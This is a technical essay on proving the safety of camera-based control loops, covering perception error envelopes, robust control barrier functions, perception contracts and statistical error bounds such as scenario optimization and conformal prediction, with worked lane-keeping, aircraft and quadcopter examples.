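Suppose two runs start at the lane centre, and the wind pushes the car 2 cm to the right at every step in one run and 2 cm to the left in the other. The envelope allows the module to read zero at every step of both runs, because this takes an error no larger than the car's offset. The controller therefore receives identical readings and gives identical commands. These move both cars equally, so the gap between them still grows by 4 cm per step. After 46 steps the gap is 1.84 m, but the safe region is 1.8 m wide, so at least one car is outside it. The argument works for any constant envelope of 0.9 m or more.

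The unsafe case requires the module to give the same misleading reading 46 times in a row. If large errors were always brief, the envelope could be narrowed by also limiting their duration, and the car might then be safe. But successive images are similar, so whatever spoils one, such as a low sun, is likely to spoil the next.

### Images that carry no information

A better network can correct some large errors, but no network can avoid error when two different offsets can produce the same image. The module returns the same estimate for both offsets, so at one of them it is wrong by at least half the distance between them. For example, strong glare can turn the image white wherever the car is. The two edges of the safe region are 1.8 m apart, so every possible module is then wrong by at least 0.9 m at one of them. That error is already large enough for the crosswind argument. A sound envelope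 for this image can only place the car somewhere on the road.

Glare of this sort occurs in realistic simulations. In the landing system that Li and colleagues studied, a bright sun in otherwise normal light kept the software from finding its reference points on the runway. A lorry that hides both lane markings has the same effect. A deliberately altered scene is worse, because the image looks normal. If someone removes the lane markings and repaints them 1.8 m to the left, the image from one offset is identical to the image of an ordinary road from an offset 1.8 m away. The module may therefore get the offset wrong even if it interprets the image perfectly.

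Once such images are in the input model, no controller can live with the resulting envelope.

### The conflict inside the controller

Some controllers take the size of the perception error into account while they run, and in these the conflict appears as an optimisation problem without a solution. They rely on a control barrier function, here written m(x), which measures the margin of safety: it is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The margin changes at a rate A(x) + C(x)u, where u is the control command, C(x) is the effect of one unit of control and A(x) is the effect of everything else. The controller chooses the command closest to the one it would otherwise give, subject to

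A(x) + C(x)u ≥ −α(m(x))

The function α increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero, so the margin is allowed to shrink quickly far from the edge but not at all at the edge.

This condition requires the true state x, and the controller has only the estimate x̂. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore subtract the most that an error of size b could matter:

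A(x̂) + C(x̂)u − b( L_A + L_α + L_C|u| ) ≥ −α(m(x̂))

Each L is the Lipschitz constant of the corresponding term. If a command satisfies this for the estimate, it satisfies the original condition for every state within b of the estimate. The term L_C|u| penalises strong commands, because a controller that is unsure which way a command will act can do harm by pressing hard. Dean and colleagues show that a suitable command exists as long as

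b < max{ |C(x̂)| / L_C , ( A(x̂) + α(m(x̂)) ) / ( L_A + L_α ) }

The condition has a solution only if the control is effective enough to outweigh the uncertainty about its effect, or the margin is large enough that the system needs no control for the moment.

In the lane, let the command u be the car's sideways speed, and let α(m) = m. There are two margins, 0.9 − x on the right and 0.9 + x on the left, and the car has to respect both. The robust conditions are

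u ≤ 0.9 − x̂ − b and u ≥ −( 0.9 + x̂ − b )

If b is 0.3 and the car seems to be at the centre, it may move left or right at up to 0.6 m/s. If b is 1.2, it must move both left and right at 0.3 m/s or more, which is impossible. The two conditions are compatible only if b is at most 0.9, the same limit as before.

Where there is only one edge, the controller can always satisfy the condition by stopping, unless the vehicle can't stop, like an aircraft on approach. For example, a warehouse robot that drives towards a shelf may go no faster than d̂ − b, its estimated distance from the shelf less the error bound. With b = 1.2 m, it halts when the shelf seems to be 1.2 m away. It never hits the shelf, but if it has to come within half a metre to pick something up, it can't do its job.

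Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the safety condition, at a large penalty, when no command satisfies it. The software then always returns a command, but that command does not necessarily keep the system safe when the perception error is too large for the condition to be met.

They tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to limit its tilt. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, the Segway left the safe set under a standard barrier controller but stayed inside it under the robust one. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images supplied the estimates. In that run, the largest error was 0.201, slightly above the controller's assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover it even though the Segway stayed safe. The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the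 state uniquely, which excludes white images and repainted lanes.

### Apparent and real impossibility

The method can fail to find a solution even when the vehicle can stay in its lane. If the lane is described by the single margin 0.81 − x², the limit on b is the larger of |x̂| and (0.81 − x̂²)/1.8. At an estimated offset of 0.37 m, both are about 0.37 m, so the method fails for any larger b, although without a crosswind the car could stay in the lane without steering. The limit is this conservative because the formula uses the steepest slopes found anywhere in the lane.

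Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, separate this kind of failure from failures that no method can repair. They point to a newer technique that checks the exact set of possible states and so avoids the loss from Lipschitz constants. But even with an exact check, there may be no safe command. In one of their examples, a system's state x drifts away from zero at a rate equal to x and must stay between −1 and 1. If the estimate is zero and the error can exceed about 0.58, the true state may be too far out on either side, and any push that helps on one side hurts on the other. A more permissive α, which lets the system approach the edge faster, raises this limit towards 1 but never past it.

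In another of their examples, the state has two components, each uncertain by 0.5. A controller that picks a safe command whenever one exists still drives the system from several starting points into a region where none exists. Nanayakkara and colleagues call this a fundamental consequence of uncertainty about the state: a controller may be able to keep the system inside a set with perfect information but not with an estimate.

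The proposed remedy confines the system to a smaller set, in which a push in one known direction always increases the margin. In the two-component example, the system has to avoid an oval region, and the remedy keeps it permanently on one side of the oval. The system can then push away from the oval as hard as necessary, whatever the error, because the command has no limit in the mathematics, though real motors and steering racks do have limits. The lane car can't use this remedy, because a push away from one edge is a push towards the other.

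An earlier paper, *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), weakens the safety claim instead. Its robust barrier function exists whenever an ordinary one does, again provided that commands are unlimited, and the controller can work without a known error size. It guarantees that the system stays in the original safe set when errors are small, but only in an inflated set when they are larger. In the lane example, the weaker guarantee might be that the vehicle stays within about 1.2 m of the centre, which is useful if there is a hard shoulder.

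### Envelopes that vary with the state

A constant envelope has to be as wide as the worst error anywhere, even if that error occurs where it does no harm. Without a crosswind, the small car with k = 0.2 tolerates an error of 4.5 − 4|x|, which is 1.2 m at an offset of 0.825 m. If errors are at most 1.2 m within that offset and at most 0.9 m beyond it, the safe region is invariant. The proof therefore succeeds with an envelope that varies with position, even though the worst error is the same as before.

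A varying envelope requires evidence from every part of the safe region, including the edges, where a test driver spends little time. Dean and colleagues derive how much data this takes, using a simplified model in which the error is at most Lγ + σ/√N. N is the number of training images from within a distance γ of the state, L describes the smoothness of the problem, and σ describes the noise in the training labels. With L = 2, γ = 5 cm and σ = 1 m, a tolerance of 0.9 m requires two nearby images and a tolerance of 0.2 m requires about a hundred. They base the model on a bound that holds with high probability, so the worst-case argument already contains a statistical premise. A varying envelope doesn't help with the module described earlier, because that module can be wrong by 1.2 m at any offset.

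Splitting the set of starting states reduces slack in the analysis, since ranges that begin narrow stay narrow for longer. It also shows which starting states are safe and which aren't. For one set of landing approaches, Li and colleagues' algorithm split the starting states five times and narrowed the lighting conditions eight times before it identified a group of starting states as a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from that group violated the safety requirement. Splitting takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables, because halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 pieces. If a proof covers only some of the pieces, the vehicle must also confirm that it is in one of those pieces before it sets off, possibly using the same camera.

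### Starting from the tolerable error

Engineers can also calculate which perception errors the loop tolerates before they look at the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and within 35° of its direction. The model divides position and heading into three bands each, so the perception module can return nine estimates.

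Their algorithm starts by allowing the module to return any estimate. It then works backwards from each failure and forbids the estimates that make it unavoidable. The result is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because the modelled aircraft is safe if and only if the module satisfies it. The assumption permits errors that don't change the controller's command or that change it harmlessly. For example, when the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing further right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable. These are the three that make the controller turn left, and two of them are wrong. When the aircraft is in the same band but parallel to the centreline, six are acceptable.

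The calculation needs no images and no input model, so it avoids any slack in a bound on the network. It also scales reasonably well, taking 82 seconds for a version with 303 possible estimates. But it yields only a requirement for the network, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove formally that the network meets that requirement. They suggest using the requirement as a monitor during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position and can check only the sequence of estimates, so it must be stricter than the full requirement. In some systems, no sequence of estimates would satisfy this stricter requirement.

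They measured how restrictive the monitor would be, using error rates from 11,108 images. The network misclassified an aircraft in the left-hand band as being in the centre band 68% of the time. The monitored system never broke the safety properties, but the probability that the monitor would abort the run tended to 1 as the run grew longer. That probability rose much more slowly with a more accurate network.

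Lyapunov perception contracts, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same order of work to continuous motion and require convergence as well as safety. A Lyapunov function V(x) measures how far the system is from its goal, and if V always decreases, the system converges on that goal. The contract is correct if V decreases for every permitted estimate whenever the system is outside a target region. With V = x², the small car has to move closer to the centre at every step. At an offset of 0.5 m, this requirement reduces the tolerable error from 2.5 m to less than 0.5 m. The car is exempt from the requirement inside the target region around the centre, because the tolerable error would otherwise shrink to zero there.

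Li and colleagues' landing system has a target error of less than 3.6 m from the reference path. They divide the aircraft's states into a fine grid and use the verifier CROWN to compute an upper limit on the rate of change of V in each cell. If the limit isn't negative in some cell outside the target, the algorithm narrows the range of environments around a nominal one and tries again. They prove that the algorithm ends with a valid contract if the system is stable in the nominal environment. The check of V is a worst-case calculation, but the evidence of conformance is still statistical.

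### Excluding conditions

Narrowing the environment removes the images that cause the problem, much as the earlier landing study removed some of its lighting conditions. The proof then shows that the aircraft lands safely if the light, or the amount of snow, is within the stated range, so a person or system has to confirm during each landing that it is.

How hard this is depends on the condition. A white image is useless for steering, but a simple program can recognise it. A program can't detect repainted markings from the image alone if they look like ordinary ones, so the vehicle would need a map, satellite positioning or another independent source. Conditions in between, such as light that is slightly too dim, need a detector that will make some errors of its own, and the safety argument must then bound those errors too. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023)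 uses rules extracted from the taxiing network as guards during operation. Li and colleagues suggest that perception contracts could also serve as monitors, but in their landing study they leave this to later work. This is difficult because a monitor has to use the contract in reverse, as Miao and colleagues' controller does.

The vehicle also needs something safe to do once it has detected the condition. An aircraft can break off the landing and go around, which Li and colleagues describe as expensive. In a crosswind that pushes it sideways 2 cm per step, the small car can hold its course without a camera for 45 steps if it starts at the lane centre, and for 30 steps if it starts 0.3 m off centre. The car can therefore tolerate a short burst of glare if it detects the glare at once, but a long burst requires another sensor or a place to stop.

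### How much better tools could help

One objection is that conservatism is a defect of present tools, and that engineers should improve the verifiers before they give up on worst-case bounds. There is good evidence for this. In the greyscale braking benchmark, a later verifier settled every case that an earlier one left undecided. The exact method for barrier functions allows commands that the Lipschitz formula rejects. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adjusts the parameters of a robust barrier function while a tracked robot is driving, by sampling errors around its current estimate, so that the protection adapts to the current uncertainty.

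All these gains come from tightening a loose envelope or a loose analysis. Tools can in principle remove either kind of slack, though doing so may take too much computation. They can't reduce an error that the module actually makes. The crosswind argument has no approximation to tighten, so even a perfect verifier would compute the same 1.2 m.

An engineer whose proof has failed can often find out why by searching for images that cause large errors. If the proven bound is 1.2 m and the search finds an image with an error of 1.2 m, the bound is tight and a better verifier won't help. If the worst error found is 0.6 m, a tighter calculation may save the proof, although the search may have missed a worse image. When the error is real but the image contains enough information to determine the position, retraining may reduce the error. If two positions produce the same image, the engineer has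 to add a sensor, change the road or accept that the claim won't cover every image.

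## Statistical error bounds and what each one guarantees

Engineers who accept a claim that doesn't cover every image can work from a sample instead of an input model. They collect N images whose true states they know, run the perception module on each one and record the errors. This requires no description of the scene or access to the network's weights, but the images must be independent draws from the distribution that the vehicle will meet in operation. Driving data often violate this assumption, but the standard statistical bounds all rely on it or on a slightly weaker version. The bounds also apply to single images, and extending them to a whole drive takes further work.

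### Two levels of probability

Suppose an engineer proposes the envelope b = 0.3 m for the small car. Its violation rate is the probability that the error on the next image exceeds 0.3 m. The true rate is 0.001, but the engineer has to infer it from N randomly drawn images, which may happen to show mostly dry roads or mostly wet ones. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, mention the extreme case in which all N draws are the same. Nobody can rule out such a sample, so no finite amount of data can establish with certainty that the violation rate is at most 0.001. The engineer can say only that the method gives a correct bound on the rate for all but a small fraction β of possible samples.

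Let S be the sample and V(S) the violation rate of the envelope that the engineer ends up with. The claim then has the form

P( V(S) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The rate V(S) is a probability over the images that the car will meet later, while the outer probability P is over the images that the engineer has already collected. Statisticians call such a claim "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" refers to ε, the share of images on which the envelope may fail, and "probably" refers to 1 − β, the confidence that the sample was good enough.

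Both ε and β must be greater than zero. If β were zero, the claim would have to hold even for the worst possible sample, which would take infinitely many images. Setting ε to zero would make the claim a worst-case bound, which a finite sample can't establish either.

The violation rate and β also have different consequences on the road. A car that processes 20 images a second with a violation rate of 0.001 has a violation every 50 seconds on average, however small β is. An unlucky sample gives every car of that model the same faulty envelope, and the fault does not average out with more driving.

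Raising confidence takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the violation rate. In most of the formulas, the number of samples N grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/β. Campi and colleagues therefore suggest setting β to 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, which is zero for practical purposes. In one of their examples, a controller design with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ takes 5,206 samples. By the same formula, β = 0.001 would take 1,982, so reducing β by a factor of ten million requires less than three times as many samples.

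### Testing a fixed envelope

The simplest case is a fixed envelope, which the engineer chooses before looking at the sample. The engineer then counts the number k of the N images that violate it.

Hoeffding's inequality, also called the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, adds a margin to the observed share. With probability at least 1 − β,

true rate ≤ k/N + √( ln(1/β) / 2N )

With 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062, which Hsieh and colleagues used for LaneNet. Reducing it to 0.001 at 99.9% confidence (β = 0.001) takes ln(1000)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 3.45 million images. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for any true failure rate, including 50%, where the observed rate varies most between samples. The formula gives the same margin for a module that almost never fails.

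The exact binomial bound, which statisticians attribute to Clopper and Pearson, makes use of the count itself. If the true rate were ε, the probability of seeing k violations or fewer would be

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of N. The engineer solves for the ε at which this sum equals β, and reports it as the upper limit. At any higher rate, so few violations would have been less likely than β.

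If there are no violations, only the first term remains and the condition is (1 − ε)^N = β, or

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = β = 0.001, this gives 6,905 images. With no violations in those images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 2.2% instead of 0.1%.

A test that allows no violations is hard to pass. The small car's module, with a true rate of exactly 0.001 at 0.3 m, would pass such a test on 6,905 images only once in a thousand attempts. To pass nine times out of ten, a module needs a true rate of about one in 65,000. The engineer can instead plan a larger test that tolerates some violations. About 9,230 images suffice for the same claim if one of them may violate the envelope. The small car's module can't support a claim of 0.1%, because that is its actual rate, but 20,000 images with the expected 20 violations would support a claim of 0.19%. The engineer has to choose N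 in advance, because β accounts for the chance of a lucky result in a single test, and adding images until the result looks good amounts to testing many times.

### Fitting an envelope to the sample

Engineers often have no envelope in advance and want to fit one to the data. In scenario optimization, they choose the d parameters of the envelope so that it is as tight as possible while containing every error in the sample. For example, they could divide the small car's safe region into ten strips, each 18 cm wide, and give each strip its own error limit. They would then minimise the sum of the ten limits. Each image adds one constraint, which requires its error to be no larger than the limit for the strip the car was in.

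Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved how well such a fit carries over to new images. They require independent samples and a convex problem, meaning that any average of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. The strip problem is convex, because averaging two sets of limits that contain all the errors gives limits that still contain them. For every convex problem with d parameters,

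P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The result holds because at most d samples determine the solution. Campi and Garatti call these support constraints, and removing any one of them changes the fit. In the lane example, they are the images with the largest error in each strip, and the engineer could delete all the others and get the same envelope. Suppose d particular images determine an envelope with violation rate α. The other N − d images must then all have fallen inside it, which has probability (1 − α)^(N−d). This is very unlikely if α is well above ε and N is large. The proof sums such probabilities over every choice of d images out of N.

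The right-hand side is the sum from the exact binomial bound, with d − 1 in place of k. Fitting ten parameters therefore requires as many samples as testing a fixed envelope and seeing nine violations, and fitting one parameter requires no extra samples.

For ε = β = 0.001 and d = 10, solving the formula numerically gives about 22,650 images. Campi and colleagues provide an explicit condition that is easier to use:

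N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/β) + d )

This gives 33,816 images, about half as many again. The difference is the price of avoiding the numerical solution.

Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 random points in a plane and the straight strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. If the horizontal axis is the car's offset and the vertical axis is the perception error, the strip is an error envelope with three parameters: two for a bias that varies linearly across the lane and one for the half-width. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. An earlier bound for the same problem gave a confidence of at least −47.4, which is uninformative because confidence can't be negative.

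The convexity requirement excludes envelopes computed by a neural network. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to decision rules that don't optimise anything. A later approach estimates the violation rate from the solution's complexity, which is the number of samples that determined it. In *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, Garatti and Campi (2021) derived confidence intervals for the rate, centred on the complexity divided by N. This helps when an envelope has many parameters but only a few images determine it.

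A single bad image can greatly loosen an envelope that has to contain every sample. Of 33,816 images from the small car, about 34 will have errors above 0.3 m. If one of these is close to 1.2 m, the limit for its strip will exceed 0.9 m, and the safety proof for a constant envelope fails as before. The engineer can discard the r worst images and fit the rest, but this raises the bound on the violation rate. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives the new bound from a short argument. Suppose the next image is added to the sample before fitting. It can violate the envelope only if, in this enlarged sample, it would have been one of the r discarded images or one of the d that determine the fit. All N + 1 images are equally likely to be in that group, so the average violation rate is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). The bound that holds with a stated confidence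 also gets weaker. If the engineer may choose the discards in any way, it includes an extra factor of C(r + d − 1, r), which is 1 when there is only one parameter.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reaches a similar result from a different starting point and has become the more common method in robotics. In the split version, the engineer sets aside a calibration set of N images not used to train the network and scores each image by the size of the network's error on it. To limit the violation rate to ε, the engineer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position ⌈(1 − ε)(N + 1)⌉ as the envelope, where the brackets mean rounding up.

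The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the order of the images carries no information. The next image's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 errors, so the probability that it is the largest is 1/(N + 1).

For ε = 0.001, 999 images are enough, and the envelope is the largest of their errors. With 998 images, the rule requires the 999th smallest of 998 scores, so the only valid envelope is infinite. Lindemann and Deshmukh, in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, call this an implicit data requirement. They also stress that the guarantee is marginal. Its single probability covers both the draw of the calibration set and the draw of the next image, so the guarantee has an ε but no β.

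### The largest of N errors

The difference between these guarantees is easiest to see with an envelope equal to the largest of N observed errors. Let U be its coverage, the probability that a new error falls within it, and suppose that no two errors are exactly equal. For U to be at most c, all N errors must have come from the lowest fraction c of the distribution, so

P( U ≤ c ) = c^N

This is the Beta(N, 1) distribution, which doesn't depend on the network, the camera or the shape of the error distribution. The three methods use it as follows.

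- Split conformal prediction reports the average. The mean coverage is N/(N + 1), so the mean violation rate is 1/(N + 1).
- Scenario optimization with one parameter reports the tail. The violation rate exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)^N.
- The exact binomial bound without violations gives the same tail. A fixed envelope that no image violates is at least as wide as the largest error, so its violation rate is no higher.

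With 999 images, the violation rate averages 0.001 across calibration sets, but it exceeds 0.001 for 37% of them and 0.0069 for one in a thousand. Keeping the rate below 0.001 for all but one set in a thousand requires 6,905 images. This is about ln(1/β) = 6.9 times as many, where β = 0.001 is the fraction of sets allowed to exceed the limit.

In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) formally connect the two theories, to their knowledge for the first time. They treat choosing a conformal envelope as a scenario problem with one parameter and r discarded samples, and show that the violation rate has a Beta(r + 1, N − r) distribution. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) gives the same law for the s-th largest score, with s = r + 1. *Multi-Variable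 Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses scenario theory to calibrate several parameters at once. With ten parameters, bounding only the average violation rate takes 9,999 images, while bounding the violation rate with 99.9% confidence takes about 22,650.

Whether the average is enough depends on how many times calibration is repeated. If each of a thousand warehouses calibrates its own robots on its own images, the violation rates will differ between sites but average at most 0.001 over many sites. A car manufacturer calibrates once and installs the result in every vehicle, so it has only one draw from the Beta distribution and needs to know how high that violation rate could be. A PAC bound also limits the average, since the mean violation rate can't exceed ε + β. An average of 0.001 by itself gives a much weaker limit on individual calibrations, guaranteeing only that at most one calibration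 set in ten has a rate above 0.01.

Lindemann and Deshmukh also describe a way to add confidence to a conformal envelope by setting the target violation rate to ε minus the Hoeffding margin √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). For ε = β = 0.001, the margin is larger than ε until N passes 3.45 million, so with less data there is no finite envelope. With the exact distribution, 6,905 images are enough to support the same claim about the largest observed error.

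A module that estimates both offset and heading needs a limit for each. Calafiore notes that engineers can calibrate the two limits separately and add the violation rates and the values of β, even if the two errors are related. With both violation rates and both values of β set to 0.0005, this takes about 15,200 images. Fitting both limits together as a scenario problem with two parameters takes about 9,230. If the engineer fixes the ratio between the limits beforehand, only one parameter is left to fit, and 6,905 images are enough.

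### Sample sizes compared

The table shows how many images each method needs when ε and β are both 0.001. Conformal prediction has no β.

| Method | Envelope | Images | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial, no violations | Fixed in advance | 6,905 | Violation rate at most 0.001, with 99.9% confidence |
| Hoeffding, gap of 0.001 | Fixed in advance | about 3.45 million | True rate at most 0.001 above the observed rate, with 99.9% confidence |
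| Scenario optimization, explicit formula | 10 parameters, convex fit to all samples | 33,816 | Violation rate at most 0.001, with 99.9% confidence |
| Split conformal prediction | Largest calibration error | 999 | Violation rate at most 0.001 on average over calibration sets |

The Hoeffding figure is 500 times the exact binomial one, mainly because the Hoeffding bound is used to estimate a rate of any size to within 0.001, which is harder. The number of images needed grows with the square of the precision. For a module that fails half the time, most of those images are unavoidable, since a standard normal approximation would still need about 2.4 million. The binomial test with no violations only has to distinguish rates above 0.001 from rates close to zero. At a rate of 0.001, violations turn up about once in a thousand images, so several thousand images without one are strong evidence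 that the rate is lower.

The scenario figure is higher than the exact binomial one because the scenario method uses the data to choose ten numbers as well as to test them, and because its explicit formula is loose. Conformal prediction needs only 999 images because its guarantee does not include a confidence level. These differences do not make one method better than another for the same job. An engineer with a fixed envelope and a good module should use the exact binomial bound, because it is never worse than Hoeffding's inequality and a computer can solve it instantly.

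### Using the same data twice

The bounds for a fixed envelope fail if the engineer has fitted the envelope to the images used for the test. For example, an engineer could collect 6,905 images and then define an envelope that equals the observed error at each sampled offset and is zero everywhere else. No image in the sample violates this envelope, so the exact binomial formula, wrongly applied, gives a violation rate of at most 0.1% with 99.9% confidence. On new images, the module violates the envelope almost every time. The formula assumes that the sample had a fair chance of containing violations, but the engineer chose the envelope so that it would contain none.

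Milder forms of reuse weaken the guarantee less, and the engineer can often compensate by testing more images. Suppose the engineer writes down 100 candidate envelopes of different shapes before the test, then picks the tightest one that no image violates. Each candidate has a probability of at most β of passing wrongly, so the probability that any of them does is at most 100β. Dividing β by 100 beforehand restores the guarantee and raises N from 6,905 to 11,508. Scenario optimization allows a choice among infinitely many envelopes, but only because at most d images can influence the choice.

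For a neural network, every training image influences every weight, and no small subset determines the fit. General learning theory still bounds how much a model with a given number of parameters can adapt to its training data, but the bound may be too loose to be useful.

### Inverse perception contracts

An inverse perception contract takes the estimate and the vehicle's own state and returns a set that should contain the true value. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) defines the contract's error as a violation rate, the probability that the true value lies outside this set.

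They built one for a small quadcopter that lands on a pad. The quadcopter's camera finds a printed marker on the pad, and a standard vision program estimates the pad's position. A motion-capture system in the room supplies the quadcopter's position. The camera and motion-capture system are not synchronised, which causes most of the perception error.

The contract is a neural network that returns an ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix C. The true position y lies inside the ellipsoid if

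g = ‖C(y − c)‖ ≤ 1

Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position y. It also penalises large volume, because a large ellipsoid is of little use for landing. The penalty for a miss is a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + (g − 1)/α), which is zero only when y is inside the ellipsoid by a margin of at least α.

Their theorem applies to the network as trained, using the N training samples. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nη²),

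violation rate ≤ average loss on the training set + (12/α) L √(p/N) + η

The loss is the hinge loss, capped at 1. The network has p parameters, and L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast g can change with them. The middle term accounts for fitting and testing on the same data. Sun and colleagues point out that this term shrinks as N grows, but that bringing the training loss to zero may require more parameters, which makes the term larger.

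The network has hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons and 12 outputs, so it has at least 9,868 parameters (p). With 5,000 training samples (N), √(p/N) is at least 1.4. A violation rate can't exceed 1, so a bound with this factor is informative only if 12L/α is small.

In the landing task, 12L/α is very large. The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside a box 5 cm high. If the pad is at the centre of such an ellipsoid, moving the ellipsoid up or down by 2.5 cm puts the pad on or outside its surface, which raises g from 0 to at least 1. If the network works in metres, changing the constants of its output layer by 0.025 can cause this movement, so L is at least 40. With α = 1, the middle term is then at least 12 × 40 × 1.4, or about 670. This term falls as α rises, but for α above 1 the loss on every sample is at least 1 − 1/α, so the total stays above 1. The theorem is true, but here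 it does not rule out a contract that is wrong every time. Reducing the middle term to 0.001 with α = 1 would take over 2 × 10¹⁵ samples.

The measured performance was far better. Sun and colleagues flew the quadcopter by hand to collect about 300 new measurements and reported an error of 0.19%. The exact count is unclear, because a single miss in 300 would be 0.33%. When they changed a camera setting so that the images lagged further behind the motion-capture data, the error rose in steps to 11.05%. They take this increase as a sign that the ellipsoids are not needlessly large, but it also means the 0.19% applies only to the original setting.

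The quadcopter landed in the target area in all ten trials with the contract. With a contract that treated the first estimate as correct, it missed in nine out of ten. This is good evidence that the contract helps, but ten landings are a weak test of reliability because ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

### Held-out data

The new measurements support a much stronger claim than the theorem does because they were not used in training. Once trained, the network is a fixed envelope with respect to new data, so the exact binomial bound applies and does not depend on the number of parameters. If the 300 measurements were independent and none had been a miss, the violation rate would be at most 2.3% with 99.9% confidence, or 1.0% with 95% confidence. These bounds are usable, although they are several times the measured 0.19%.

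The standard remedy is to divide the data into two parts, use the first freely to design the envelope, and keep the second for a single test. This leaves less data for training. If Sun and colleagues had set aside 1,000 of their 5,000 samples and found no violations among them, they could have claimed a violation rate of at most 0.69% with 99.9% confidence, again assuming independence. To claim at most 0.1% with the same confidence, they would have needed 6,905 held-out samples with no violations.

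The engineer can also use the held-out data to enlarge an envelope that is slightly too small. For each held-out measurement, the engineer computes g, the factor by which the ellipsoid would have to be scaled to reach the true position. If the largest value among 6,905 measurements is 1.3, the engineer makes every ellipsoid 1.3 times as large in each direction. The neural network has already set the ellipsoids' shapes, so this scale factor is the only parameter fitted to the held-out data. The scenario bound with d = 1 therefore applies, and the violation rate is at most 0.001 with 99.9% confidence.

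That guarantee still holds on average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small. If the network is overconfident in exactly those cases, the violation rate at landing will be higher than the average. The engineer can address this by calibrating only on held-out measurements with small ellipsoids, but has to collect enough of them.

An error rate measured on held-out data needs a confidence limit before it can bound the true rate. Miao and colleagues also learned an inverse contract for their cruise-control system by training a network with random weights and collecting its varying answers into a set. On scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but they give no confidence limit for this figure. Even if it came from 1,000 independent pairs, the 99.9% upper confidence limit on how often the set misses the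 true state would be about 12%, compared with the measured 8.8%. They correctly note that no other method of learning the contract from data would guarantee perfect conformance either, but calibrating on held-out data would at least limit how often these misses occur.

If the module fails the test and the engineers retrain it in response to the failures, the held-out set has become training data, and the next test needs new images. Even with new images, repeated testing increases the chance that a module with too high a violation rate passes. A team that tests 100 versions of a module, each with a violation rate just above 0.001, on 6,905 new images per version has nearly a 10% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall confidence at 99.9%, the team has to divide β among all the tests it intends to run, which for 100 tests raises the requirement to 11,508 images each.

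## From a bound on single images to a bound on a whole run

The safety proof requires the perception error to stay inside the envelope at every step of a run. Most statistical bounds only limit the probability that the error leaves the envelope on a single randomly drawn image. To use such a bound in the proof, an engineer has to convert it into a limit on the probability that a run contains any violation.

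### Adding up the steps

Suppose a run lasts T steps and the violation rate, averaged over those steps, is ε. The run then contains Tε violations on average. A run that contains any violations has at least one and at most T of them, so

ε ≤ P(at least one violation in the run) ≤ Tε

The right-hand side is the union bound, which adds the probabilities of the separate violations and ignores overlap between them. The true share reaches Tε only if no run has more than one violation, and falls to ε only if every affected run violates the envelope at every step.

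The small lane-keeping car processes 20 images a second, so 1,000 steps take 50 seconds. With a violation rate of 0.001 per image, the union bound on the share of affected runs is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. For the bound to be at most 1%, the violation rate must be at most 0.00001 per image. Showing this with an exact binomial test takes about 690,800 independent images without a violation, compared with 6,905 for a rate of 0.001.

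If violations were independent between images, the allowed rate would hardly change, rising from 0.00001 to 0.00001005. The union bound is loose mainly when violations cluster, because many of them then occur in the same run.

### Scoring whole runs

The same difficulty arises in conformal prediction, because successive images within a run are not exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat complete runs as the exchangeable units, since these can be exchangeable. The engineer records many runs and calibrates a separate bound for each step from the errors at that step across all the runs. In a run of T steps, each bound is calibrated to hold with probability 1 − δ/T so that all T bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

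With δ = 1% and T = 1,000, the bound at each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.00001, and a finite bound requires at least 99,999 calibration runs. At 50 seconds each, those runs take about 58 days of continuous driving.

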